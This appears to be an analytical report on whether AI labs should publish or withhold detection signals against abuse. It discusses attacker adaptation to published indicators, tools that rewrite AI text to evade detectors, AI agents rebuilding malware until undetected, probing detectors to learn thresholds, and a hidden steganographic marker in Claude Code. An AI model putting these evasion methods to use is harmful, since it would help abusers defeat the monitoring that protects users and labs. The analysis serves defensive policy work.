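An attacker may need to change very little after a signal is published, as the APT17 case shows. The group's malware searched a Microsoft website for the encoded address of its control server, which was placed between two misspelt words from the name "Microsoft Corporation". FireEye and Microsoft shut this down and described the method publicly. Three months later, the malware was searching for an encoded address between a misspelt declaration of love and the same phrase backwards. A detection rule that searched for the old words would have missed the new version, but one that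 searched for an encoded address between fixed markers might still have caught it.

Other groups also changed as little as they could. A suspected criminal group that sent malicious Word documents rewrote the documents' code in March 2016, the day after two security firms had finished blogging about them, and again in May. It still sent businesses carefully tailored emails. A lab therefore risks less by publishing an actor's general behaviour (level 2) than by publishing the exact text or number its detector looks for.

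FireEye could observe these groups only where it had products or investigators. A group that seemed to have stopped might have changed so much that FireEye no longer recognised it. This uncertainty matters most for FIN4, the only case in the table where exposure seems to have ended an operation. Dennesen and Siedlarz regard the loss of visibility as a real drawback of publishing, which an analyst should weigh against the help a report gives to victims.

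### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

FireEye's analysts and the Delft researchers used different kinds of evidence, which may explain the apparent conflict between their findings. The analysts called public exposure a major trigger for change, whereas the Delft researchers found that attackers had mostly moved on before publication. The analysts chose cases that showed clear reactions or a striking lack of one, and they looked at whole groups that a report had named and at changes in those groups' tools. The Delft study mostly counted network addresses, few of which the firms had linked to any known group.

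A group can also abandon its addresses without otherwise changing its behaviour. If APT28 replaced its servers every two weeks, nearly all of them would be out of use by the time a slow feed listed them. The Delft method would count them as abandoned before publication, even though the group kept attacking.

A small average effect can hide strong reactions. Suppose a firm publishes 100 addresses, of which attackers have already dropped 81, and each of the other 19 appears in the records on one day in five. If attackers dropped all 19 on the day of publication, the average daily chance of a sighting across the 100 addresses would fall by only 3.8 percentage points. That is close to the 3.2 points in the study, although there is no evidence in the data that attackers behaved this way.

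One of FireEye's cases follows the Delft pattern. In October 2014, a coalition of security firms publicly acted against HIKIT, a tool that APT17 valued highly. FireEye saw no new use of HIKIT after that, but its last sample from a victim's computer dates from 28 September, before the announcement. APT17 may have noticed the preparations, or it may have been changing tools anyway. The group continued to use several other tools.

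Bouwman and colleagues suggest that attackers may have learned to expect publication and now replace their infrastructure before anyone exposes it. They compare this to spammers, who responded to years of blocklisting by changing addresses so quickly that they used 66 percent of them for only one day. If hackers have done the same, the general practice of publishing IOCs burdens them heavily, even though publishing any one IOC makes hardly any difference. The data cannot distinguish this explanation from other reasons for changing servers often. If the explanation is right, though, a lab gains little by withholding an address, because the attacker was going to discard it anyway.

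### Some indicators last for years

Three state-backed groups differed greatly in how quickly they replaced their domains, according to SANS Institute's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025). Domains lasted an average of 591 days for APT10, a Chinese group, and 403 days for APT38, a North Korean one. The median for APT29, a Russian group, was 40 days.

The samples are small (30 domains each for APT10 and APT38, and 91 for APT29) and come from different periods. The APT29 domains date from campaigns in 2023 and 2024, while the others date from campaigns between 2014 and 2018 and have had more time to age. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter. A lab that publishes a new APT29 domain probably loses a few weeks of detection, but an APT10 domain might have kept working for a year or more.

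The same differences affect how long defenders should keep searching for an indicator. MISP, a widely used platform for sharing threat data, can lower an indicator's score as it ages. Its standard formula gave an 18-day-old APT29 domain a score of 64 out of 100. In the study, adjusting the formula for that group's habits lowered the score to 3.25.

File hashes lasted longer than domains for all three groups, averaging 3,140 days for APT10 and 601 for APT38. SANS Institute presents this as contrary to the pyramid of pain, which ranks hashes as the easiest indicator for attackers to change. But the study measured a hash's life from the file's first submission to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to its last. Researchers can upload an old sample long after attackers have stopped using it. APT10's files came from a campaign that ran from 2014 to 2018, so their average life of more than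 eight years must include time outside that campaign.

Long lifetimes also don't mean that hashes are hard to replace. An attacker can switch to a new version of a program in seconds while copies of the old one stay on victims' computers for years. A published hash can help find those copies, but it will not stop the next version. The study did not compare lifetimes before and after publication, so it cannot show whether publishing shortened any of them.

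### Telltale signs of AI-written text

Signs of AI-written text are a useful comparison because many people learn about them at once. For months before OpenAI's October 2025 report, people online had discussed the em dash, a long dash that chatbots use often, as a possible sign of AI. OpenAI found that a scam network, probably based in Cambodia, had asked ChatGPT to leave em dashes out or had apparently removed them by hand. The company thought the scammers might be reacting to the online discussion or to earlier bans.

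The network needed one extra instruction to remove the em dashes from its messages. OpenAI could see that instruction and still banned the accounts. Recipients saw only the messages, so any who had learned to distrust em dashes lost a clue. The instruction could even serve OpenAI as a weak signal, although many honest users presumably ask for the same thing.

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found a similar change in academic writing by counting words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. In March and April 2024, other researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". From April, those words became less common in new abstracts, and so did "delve". Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept becoming more common.

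Geng and Trotta conclude that some authors had learned which words looked suspicious and avoided them. Another team had instead linked the decline of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline came too early for a new model to have caused it. But a difference of about a month is weak evidence, especially when the counts are monthly.

The continued rise of "significant" fits their explanation. Their paper on that word had only 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for two papers on the words that declined, so fewer authors would have heard about it. But they also note that "significant" is so common in research that it would hardly make a reader suspicious. A new model might also have used "delve" less while still overusing "significant". Publicity probably contributed to the decline, but the study cannot isolate its effect.

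These authors were mostly not attackers, and there is no sign that they stopped using chatbots. In a small experiment, Geng and Trotta told a model not to use four of the suspicious words when it revised abstracts. It used them less often but did not stop entirely. Geng and Trotta argue that common words can still reveal AI's influence on a large collection of papers. "Is" and "are", for instance, have continued to decline. These shifts are too small to help much in judging a short text, so the signals that still work after publication are also the least able to identify a particular author.

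Wikipedia volunteers compiled a much longer list, the advice page "Signs of AI writing", to help editors find undisclosed chatbot text. It describes typical phrases and formatting, with real examples. By January 2026, somebody had turned the list into a rewriting tool called the Humanizer. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes it as a plugin that gives Anthropic's Claude Code the list as instructions on what to avoid. Nous Research's *Humanizer*, a set of instructions for the company's AI agent, also draws on the Wikipedia page.

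A list of signs does not necessarily defeat a trained detector. When the Tech Brew reporter ran a passage of about 50 words through the plugin, it made the language more concrete, but the detector GPTZero still rated the result as 100 percent AI-written. One short passage proves very little, but *IdeaLens* (2026) reports a broader comparison of detection rates before and after various tools and attacks altered AI-written documents. The average rate fell by 4.9 percentage points for Pangram 4, a commercial detector, and by 42.6 points for another detector, EditLens-3B.

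*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a much worse result. Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96 percent of AI-written text after a commercial tool called Undetectable AI had rewritten it. *IdeaLens* averages over many attacks, including crude ones such as inserting invisible spaces, whereas this result concerns a single product whose maker offers a refund if a detector flags its output. That promise gives the company good reason to keep testing its tool against detectors, which can reveal far more than any list of suspicious words.

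The volunteers know that people can misuse their list. They warn on the page that merely fixing the signs "could just make detection harder", because the signs often point to more serious problems in the text. The list remains public, and as of October 2026 it still described several signs as common in new AI-written text, including leftover formatting symbols and disclaimers about the availability of sources. Evidently, many people who paste chatbot text into Wikipedia do not remove signs that anyone can look up. A signal may therefore still catch careless people long after publication has made it useless against careful ones.

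### Malware that AI agents rebuild

In most of these cases, people needed at least some time and effort to adapt. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 handed much of this work to AI. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared the new version for use. Other automated workflows registered domains and set up servers for phishing emails. People stepped in mainly to refine the workflows.

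The agents reacted to detection, so the group did not have to wait for a public report to adapt. A signature can start losing its value against such a group as soon as a security product uses it. Keeping the signature out of a threat report would preserve it only if the group could not test its malware against a product that contained it. If the group can run such tests, publication makes less difference to the attackers and to how long the signature lasts.

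Anthropic concludes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", because capable attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders can develop them. It qualifies this with "at least in theory". The case study does not include how long a rebuild took or how long each new version went undetected, so defenders cannot use it to estimate how much sooner their signatures will stop working.

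Fast reactions are also not new. APT3 changed its emails and malware within a day in 2015, long before AI agents could help. Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. APT29 was already using short-lived domains in 2023 and 2024, according to the SANS Institute study. For a group like this, AI may mainly reduce the effort of doing something it already did well.

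AI agents could make more difference to weaker groups. Dennesen and Siedlarz expected exposure to disrupt groups with few tools and little ability to adapt. If such groups can easily get agents to rebuild their malware, they may begin to react as quickly as APT3 did. Attackers would also have less reason to keep an old tool just to avoid the work of replacing it. They would then respond faster today than they did in the FireEye cases, at least when changing malware and infrastructure.

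Other signals may last longer, because rebuilding a program does not change which governments a group wants to spy on or its need to trick people into giving up access to their accounts. The rebuilding also created new evidence, because the group used Claude to identify and modify the parts that security products had flagged. An AI lab can look for accounts that repeatedly alter software to escape detection, although Anthropic does not say whether it found this group that way.

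Anthropic published indicators of compromise for the case anyway. The agents may have replaced the listed indicators before the report appeared, but they could not remove them from network records that victims had already stored. An organisation that searches its records for them can still discover an old break-in and begin to investigate what the group took.

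## Can a detection method be kept secret?

A lab that withholds a detection method gains nothing if attackers discover it anyway. Attackers can compare the accounts a lab bans with those it misses, submit test cases, read leaked code, or reverse-engineer software the lab has installed on their machines. How long a secret lasts depends largely on how easily they can do these things. Some methods keep working after attackers learn of them, so a lab has little reason to hide those.

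### Why detectors differ from ciphers

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. The best known, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, and the correspondents should be able to change it whenever they like. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, likewise assumed in 1949 that "the enemy knows the system being used". Security specialists call the opposite approach, relying on attackers' ignorance of the design, "security through obscurity", mostly as a criticism.

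Modern encryption supports Kerckhoffs. Anyone can read the design of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. It has been a standard since 2001, and its deployed version has withstood every significant attack so far, including much non-public testing by the US National Security Agency, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*. An AES key is at least 128 random bits, and someone who suspects that a key has leaked can replace it in a moment with another just as good.

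A detector rarely has anything like a key. The payroll lab could treat the three numbers in its rule (five accounts per card, twenty minutes and a score of 0.4) as its key and change them every week, but only a few values would separate fraudsters from honest customers. A limit of two accounts per card, for example, would flag many small firms. The fraudsters also don't need the exact numbers, because they can get past every version of the rule by buying one card per account. The lab would then have to find another habit that sets fraudsters apart, which may take months.

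Random inspection comes closer to Kerckhoffs's ideal. Suppose the lab announces that its staff review 2 percent of accounts, drawn at random each week. Attackers can know this policy in full and still not know which accounts will be reviewed. The draw acts as the key, and the lab replaces it every week with no extra effort. In any one week, the staff have a 54 percent chance of reviewing at least one of the payroll group's 38 accounts. The drawback is that they must also review many other accounts, nearly all of which belong to honest people.

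### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Kerckhoffs's principle conflicts with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four types of case, illustrated here with the payroll group.

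| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A domain the group has already dropped, which universities can look for in old records |
| Military | High | Low | The exact thresholds, which the lab tuned to its own customers |
| Information sharing | High | High | The shared-card pattern, which other AI labs could look for |
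| Public domain | Low | Low | The fact that the lab uses classifiers |

Swire argues that a hidden defence works best against a first attack. It works much less well if attackers can easily try again, learn from each attempt and tell each other what they learned. An army that storms a fort may get only one chance to discover a hidden trap, whereas hackers can attack a firewall thousands of times. Swire therefore expects secrecy to protect firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms less than it protects military bases.

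In *Security & Obscurity*, an exchange on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker with one copy of any program can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that this fails when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access to it. An AI lab's classifiers fall between these two cases. They run on the lab's servers, so attackers cannot get a copy, but anyone with an account can send them requests. A ban stops an attacker only until they open another account. Identity checks can therefore protect a lab's other detection signals by making new accounts harder to open.

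The model ranks its factors as high or low instead of producing a number, so the security specialist Adam Shostack, reviewing a draft in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), called it only "semi-mathematical." In a comment on the blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. He thought surveillance was the one clear case where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret. Much of a lab's account monitoring resembles surveillance in this respect, because users notice at once when a classifier blocks a request but cannot tell when an investigator is comparing payment records.

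### What attackers learn from bans

Banning accounts reveals some information about how the lab found them. A banned user learns that something exposed the account, and someone who runs many accounts can compare the banned ones with those that survived. If the payroll lab banned the 13 accounts on one card and left the other 25 running for another week, the group would immediately suspect the card. If the lab banned all 38 on the same day, the group would also have to consider the common starting time, the emails and the fake login page.

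Anthropic follows a similar practice against illicit distillation. It tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation and then act against the whole operation, instead of banning the accounts one by one. Anthropic says this makes enforcement more effective. It should also give attackers fewer separate outcomes to compare when they try to work out the detection method, although the accounts can keep doing harm while Anthropic waits.

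Account operators can also learn from the accounts that survive. After Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that served Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Whoever managed the pools could infer that the second had so far avoided whatever exposed the first. The sudden move of similar traffic may also have given Anthropic evidence that the same people used both pools.

### Probing and the Carnival Booth

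Attackers can learn what a detector reacts to, without risking a real operation, by sending it harmless test cases and watching the result. This is called probing. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at MIT, showed how terrorists could use probing to defeat airport screening without learning the secret profile behind it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system in 1999. It compared data about each passenger with a secret profile and calculated a threat score. On each flight it flagged the 3 to 8 percent of passengers with the highest scores, plus a few others at random. But passengers could easily tell when they had been flagged, because staff unpacked their bags or took them aside for questions. After several such searches, Charles Simonyi, then Microsoft's chief architect, realised that the label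 on his bags meant he had been flagged.

Chakrabarti and Strauss named their method after the fairground stall where anyone can step up and see whether they win. In their method, a terrorist group sends its members on ordinary flights without weapons. It sets aside anyone the airport flags and keeps testing the others until it finds a member who regularly gets through, then sends that person on the attack.

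In their numerical example, an airport has enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. With CAPS, it chooses 6 percent by score and 2 percent at random. A member who has learned that CAPS does not flag them faces only the 2 percent. If the airport chose everyone at random, that member would face the full 8 percent, however many test flights they had taken. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75 percent of the time and an ordinary check 25 percent of the time. The chances of catching the attacker are then:

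random selection: 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29 percent

CAPS after successful probing: 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26 percent

The difference is three percentage points, although the paper gives it as four. Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several profiles and numbers of test flights. CAPS did worse than random selection once the group waited for four test flights without a flag, and the score was useless after six. More accurate profiles made little difference.

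The catch rates are arbitrary, as Chakrabarti and Strauss acknowledge, and the comparison favours random selection because it covers only attackers who probe. If CAPS flagged 40 percent of the attackers who had not tested it, then on the same assumptions the airport would catch 46 percent of these attackers, compared with 29 percent under random selection. CAPS would then catch more attackers overall unless at least about 85 percent of them had probed it successfully. The paper's claim that profiling is bound to be less secure than random selection is therefore too strong. A secret profile can still be useful against careless attackers, provided that careful ones don't cause most of the damage.

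The payroll group could probe the lab's card rule in much the same way. It puts four accounts on one card, and they survive. It puts six on a second card and five on a third, and all of those are banned. With 15 accounts and three cards, the group has learned that the limit is four accounts per card. A real lab can make this harder. If it takes nine days to ban the accounts, three successive tests take almost four weeks, although every day of delay also protects fraudsters who are not running a test. If the lab sometimes bans accounts for other reasons, the group may draw the wrong conclusion.

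Large-scale probing already happens. Anthropic reports that one lab trying to copy Claude tested thousands of request variants and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

### Leaks and surplus machines

Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot about a system without interacting with the live version. Chakrabarti and Strauss based their description of CAPS on news articles, interviews with airport staff, a government commission's report, leaks in the congressional record and prototypes from companies bidding to build later versions. None of these sources contained the profile, but together they gave enough detail to plan an attack on the system.

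Secret equipment can also end up on the open market, where anyone can buy it. UC San Diego researchers bought a government-surplus Secure 1000, a body scanner once used at American airports, after finding it on eBay. Their laboratory tests showed that attackers who studied the scanner and adapted could defeat it. The authorities had evaluated the scanner in secret, which had kept independent experts from finding these weaknesses earlier.

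A company can also reveal its methods by mistake. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic leaked about 512,000 lines of code, and developers were examining them within hours, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. They found an undisclosed detector that searched users' prompts for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks". Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, described it as a way to measure whether users were becoming more frustrated from one version to the next. The detector did not change Claude's answers, and nobody had a reason to evade it. If Anthropic had built an abuse detector in the same way, the leak would have disclosed the rule itself (level 5).

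If a classifier leaked, an attacker with a copy could test messages against it in private, as often as necessary and without an account that the lab could ban. Aitel's objection would then apply in full, even though the classifier's millions or billions of numerical weights would not give the attacker a readable list of forbidden phrases.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Claude Code runs partly on the user's computer, so anyone can study that part. In June 2026, an independent developer who writes as Thereallo inspected a copy out of concern for privacy. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) describes a hidden marker that the program could add to users' requests. Steganography means hiding information in something that looks innocent.

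The marker affected people who had set Claude Code to send requests through another address instead of directly to Anthropic. Resellers need to do this, but so do many companies with internal gateways. The program checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, whether the address was on a list of Chinese companies, AI firms and resellers, and whether it contained the name of a Chinese AI lab. It recorded the results by making tiny changes to the punctuation in a sentence that gave the model the date. Hardly anyone would have noticed the changes, but Anthropic's servers could have detected them. The program stored its lists in scrambled form, together with the key for unscrambling them.

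Thereallo guessed that Anthropic wanted to find unauthorised resellers and distillation campaigns. An Anthropic engineer confirmed this on X and called the marker "an experiment we launched in March", according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026). Malwarebytes speculates that an American decision on 12 June to suspend foreigners' access to the models may have prompted the marker, but the marker had launched about three months earlier. Anthropic moved quickly to remove the code once the discovery spread. By 7 July, it had not published a detailed account of what had happened, and Penligent, a security company, found no official notice listing all the affected versions.

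Thereallo accepted Anthropic's aim but objected to the concealment. Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field and mentioned it in the release notes. Claude Code can read users' files and run commands on their machines, so its users have to trust it. Thereallo argued that hiding the signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". A serious adversary could easily have avoided the marker, so Thereallo thought it mostly penalised ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups.

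There is still a reasonable case for the experiment. Resellers would probably have removed or falsified a documented field once they read about it, whereas no one publicly reported the hidden version for at least three months. If Anthropic used that time to work out which accounts belonged to resellers, it kept that knowledge after the marker was gone. Investigators could have used those accounts' payment methods and contacts to find others. In Swire's terms, Anthropic had the advantage of a first encounter, which it could not expect to have again.

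Anthropic has not said how many resellers the marker exposed or how many legitimate companies it flagged, so its publications don't show whether the benefit outweighed the harm. Alibaba banned Claude Code over the affair, but the ban is unlikely to have hurt Anthropic much, because Anthropic does not support use from China and accuses Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it has measured. Ordinary developers' distrust of Anthropic matters more. Anthropic could have reduced it by announcing that Claude Code checks for unauthorised resale, without disclosing the lists or how it sends the result. The announcement would have given resellers a reason to look for the check sooner, but users who found it would have known why it was there.

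### Rules that allow for gaming

Since secrets leak, a lab might instead design its detection rule on the assumption that attackers know it. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a "Jury", who publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who may alter a case before the Jury classifies it.

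The classifier *f* gives each case 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. Changing a case from *x* to *y* costs the Contestant *c*(*x*, *y*), and the Contestant chooses the *y* that makes

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

as large as possible. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, the distance from −1 to 1, so the Contestant will pay anything less than 2 for it. The Jury wants its decision about the altered case to match the truth about the original one.

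For example, suppose a lab gives full access only to accounts with a long payment history. Honest customers have at least seven months and fraudsters have at most six. Each extra month costs 0.5, perhaps the fee for keeping an idle account. If the lab requires seven months, a fraudster with four can get in by buying three more for 1.5. If the lab requires ten, a fraudster with six would have to pay 2, which is no longer worthwhile, while an honest customer with seven can still reach ten for 1.5. The lab now classifies everyone correctly even though the rule is public.

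Hardt and colleagues prove that a Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule of this kind when costs are "separable". This roughly means that each state has a number, and the cost of moving to a new state is the new state's number minus the old one's, or zero if the new number is lower. The best rule is then a threshold on that number. The proof assumes that the Jury knows the cost function and has enough correctly labelled examples, and that the Contestant chooses its best response.

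Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 7,076 short posts, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing local places. They treated a post's length as easy to change and its links and phone numbers as hard to give up, since a spammer who removes them loses customers. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when spammers altered their posts only a little and the assumptions about difficulty were partly wrong. But the researchers simulated the spammers' changes, and they call the exact difficulty values they assigned "rather arbitrary".

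The guarantee is much weaker outside these conditions. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separable costs a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement. Hardt and colleagues show that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. A lab can still look for a rule that works reasonably well, but it cannot count on finding the best one.

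The higher bar also burdens honest people. In the example, customers with seven to nine months of history have to spend money to prove what was already true. Some can afford this less easily, and *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a classifier more robust to gaming can widen the gap in costs between disadvantaged and advantaged groups.

### When hiding the rule causes more errors

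A firm might try to get the best of both approaches by designing a rule to withstand gaming and then keeping it secret. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that this can backfire. In their model, people who cannot see the rule *f* estimate it from other people's outcomes. They then alter their own cases to suit the estimate, written *f̂*. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

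price of opacity = error when people respond to *f̂* − error when people respond to *f*

If the result is positive, the firm makes fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

In the payment example, suppose the lab hides its ten-month requirement. Honest customers with eight months hear from acquaintances that nine seem to be enough, so they buy one more month and the lab rejects them. If they overestimate the requirement, some will give up because it looks too expensive. Fraudsters with six months or less would have stayed out either way, so secrecy creates new errors without preventing any.

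Hiding a rule can also correct errors, because someone the public rule would have wrongly accepted may guess the hidden rule wrong and be rejected. But Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must raise the overall error rate (a positive "price of opacity") if the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate. Suppose the public rule misjudges 3 percent of people and secrecy changes the outcome for 10 percent. At most 3 points of that change can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the overall error rate rises by at least 4 points. Below the threshold, secrecy can raise or lower the error rate, and Ghalme and colleagues construct a case in which it helps.

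One simulation of applicants' behaviour used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site. When applicants had few examples to learn from, a hidden lending rule had an error rate about 9 percentage points higher than a public one. With 4,096 examples each, the difference was still about 4 points. Applicants with few examples did worst. About half of the qualified applicants whom the public rule would have accepted were rejected because they had misjudged the hidden rule.

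These results do not carry over directly to banning fraudsters. The comparison uses the same rule in both conditions, and that rule was designed for people who know it. A lab that intends to keep its rule secret can choose a different one, perhaps with a lower threshold. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm can in principle learn a good rule for people who don't know it, as long as the firm knows how they will respond. In the model, people also learn only from a sample of other people's results, whereas a determined attacker can design tests.

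Most importantly, loan applicants have to meet a standard, and honest ones benefit from knowing what it is, while nearly all of a lab's customers pass its abuse checks without trying. The model fits best where honest use looks suspicious. A call centre may pay for 38 accounts with three company cards and have all its staff start at nine, just like the payroll group. If the lab said that shared cards attract attention, the manager could register the accounts as one business. A lab can give such customers a way to identify themselves without publishing its thresholds, though it may owe more to the people it flags.

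### Which signals can attackers fake?

Governments and companies often claim that people will game any decision system whose workings they know. They use this argument to keep systems secret in areas as different as tax audits, counterterrorism, credit and life insurance, according to NYU Law's *Inner Workings*. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg argue that such blanket claims are overblown. They say gaming depends on how closely a signal is tied to what the decision-maker wants to know, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to a wrong decision.

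The table applies these criteria to signals from this section and the payroll case.

| Signal | Tie to the abuse | Ease of altering it | Does altering it mislead the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a spam post | Loose | Very easy | Yes |
| Link in a spam post | Close | Easy, but the spammer loses visitors | Partly, though the post also does less harm |
| 38 accounts on three cards | Loose | Possible for the price of more cards | Yes |
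| Claude Code's time zone and address | Loose | Very easy | Yes |
| Many emails asking strangers for bank details | Close | Impossible without giving up this fraud | No |

The criteria distinguish sensibly between the signals. The payroll group cannot do without its mass emails, so that signal still works after disclosure, although the lab should still protect the weights and thresholds of the classifier that looks for them. The Claude Code marker would have stopped working once disclosed, so Anthropic's concern about disclosing it was realistic, whether or not it was right to hide the marker.

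However, Cofone and Strandburg's conclusion that people can game decisions in only a narrow range of situations applies less well to AI labs. Most borrowers and taxpayers have one identity and one financial history, while a fraud group can open hundreds of accounts and needs only some of them to stay open. Three of the five signals in the table are open to gaming, including shared payment methods and technical traces, the two that AI labs have mainly used to link accounts.

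The Carnival Booth argument exposes a further gap. The terrorists in that example looked for a member whose real characteristics happened to produce a low score, so they did not have to alter any signal. Online attackers can do something similar by taking over an identity that already looks trustworthy. Anthropic reports that proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. A thief who steals a key also gets the owner's real payment history, and a long history is expensive to fake.

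Signals tied to the abuse itself are harder to avoid in this way. If the payroll group steals a university's key, the group passes every check on the account's age and payments, but it still has to use the account to write to strangers and ask for their bank details.

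## Who is helped by shared signals, and do they have to be public?

The payroll group can replace a published domain or buy more cards, so those signals can become less useful to a lab once it publishes them. Other people may gain more than the lab loses, depending on what they can do with the signals. Some would gain just as much if the lab shared the signals privately, and attackers would be less likely to see them.

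### Who can use which signal

| Who gains | Most useful level of detail | Use in the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Past victims | 3 (indicators), with dates | Universities search old records for payroll-check.example |
| Network defenders | 3, as early as possible | Mail filters and firewalls block the domain |
| Other AI labs | 4 (account signals) and 2 (behaviour) | They look for the same cards and working hours among their own customers |
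| Platforms and hosting companies | 3, with 2 as an explanation | An email provider closes the sending addresses, and a host removes the fake login page |
| Researchers and journalists | 2, with enough of 3 and 4 to test the claims | They compare the group with earlier payroll frauds |

Past victims are the hardest to reach privately. The payroll lab can see which universities the group mentioned to the chatbot, but the group may have written to others without the chatbot's help. If the lab publishes the domain, any university can search its own records for it.

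Other AI labs can use information that a university cannot. OpenAI's October 2025 report mentions a covert influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year. OpenAI linked the operation to an actor it had banned in 2024, in a case it called "A2Z". It credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the discovery, and cited the case as a striking example of how threat actors move between models.

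OpenAI does not explain which details revealed the link or whether it led to new bans. Both companies had already acted against the operation, so the clearest benefit was learning more about one actor. A private message from Anthropic might have achieved that too. But because both companies published, outsiders also learned that a competitor with its own records had recognised the operation Anthropic described.

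### Phishing lists that competitors kept to themselves

Banks hire take-down companies to get fake copies of their websites removed. In the 2000s, these companies claimed to do so within hours, but the computer scientists Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton found that the average site survived for days. To find out why, they analysed six months of phishing reports from several sources in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008). Take-down companies were sending their lists of phishing sites to the researchers but not to each other. If company A found a site imitating one of company B's clients, A had no contract to remove it, and B might never hear of it.

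The researchers had both companies' lists, so they could measure how long phishing sites lasted. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Clayton's summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that a site stayed up about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of it, and two days longer on average when the company learned of it late. Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing between just these two companies put an extra $326 million a year at risk. Moore said in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* that more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the company that held the contract.

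These figures probably overstate what sharing alone would have achieved. The researchers observed which sites each company missed rather than withholding sites at random. The missed sites may have been better hidden, which would also have kept them up longer. The dollar estimate comes from what Clayton calls a "rough and ready" model and measures money at risk, not money stolen.

Moore and Clayton proposed that take-down companies give their raw lists to competitors, who would pick out the sites imitating their own clients, as Moore explained in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*. Eric Olson, a vice president at the security company Cyveillance, objected in a comment on Clayton's post. He argued that finding phishing sites takes expensive technology and staff, and that companies forced to give the results to weaker competitors would invest in something else,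 leaving banks with the worst providers. He also rejected Clayton's comparison with antivirus companies, which have shared samples of suspect code since the early 1990s.

Olson's objection applies less to AI labs, which sell access to models, not lists of fraudsters. The payroll lab would lose no customers by telling a competitor about payroll-check.example. It would not need to tell the public either, because a private exchange between two companies would have closed the gap that Moore and Clayton found.

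### Notices to people who can fix the problem

A defender who receives a signal still has to act on it. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested whether notices lead to action. They used two months of reports to StopBadware, a non-profit that collected reports of websites spreading malware. They sent notices to those who could act, such as site owners and hosting companies, with detailed notices for some sites and minimal ones for others. They then compared both groups with sites for which they sent no notice.

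Within a day, 32 percent of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13 percent of those without a notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62 and 45 percent. Minimal notices worked about as well as none, and a second notice from another source did not help. A university is therefore more likely to act on payroll-check.example if the lab explains that the page imitates a bank's login form and says when the group last used it. The lab can give these details without describing its detector.

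Later studies support the main finding. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* describes a randomised experiment in which researchers sent notices about infected websites in the name of an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed notices again increased cleanup, but the researchers found no evidence that the sender's reputation mattered. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined 760,935 hijacked websites that Google had identified. Direct contact with a site's owner increased the likelihood of cleanup by more than 50 percent and shortened infections by at least 62 percent. This second study was observational, so the owners Google could reach may have been more attentive than the rest.

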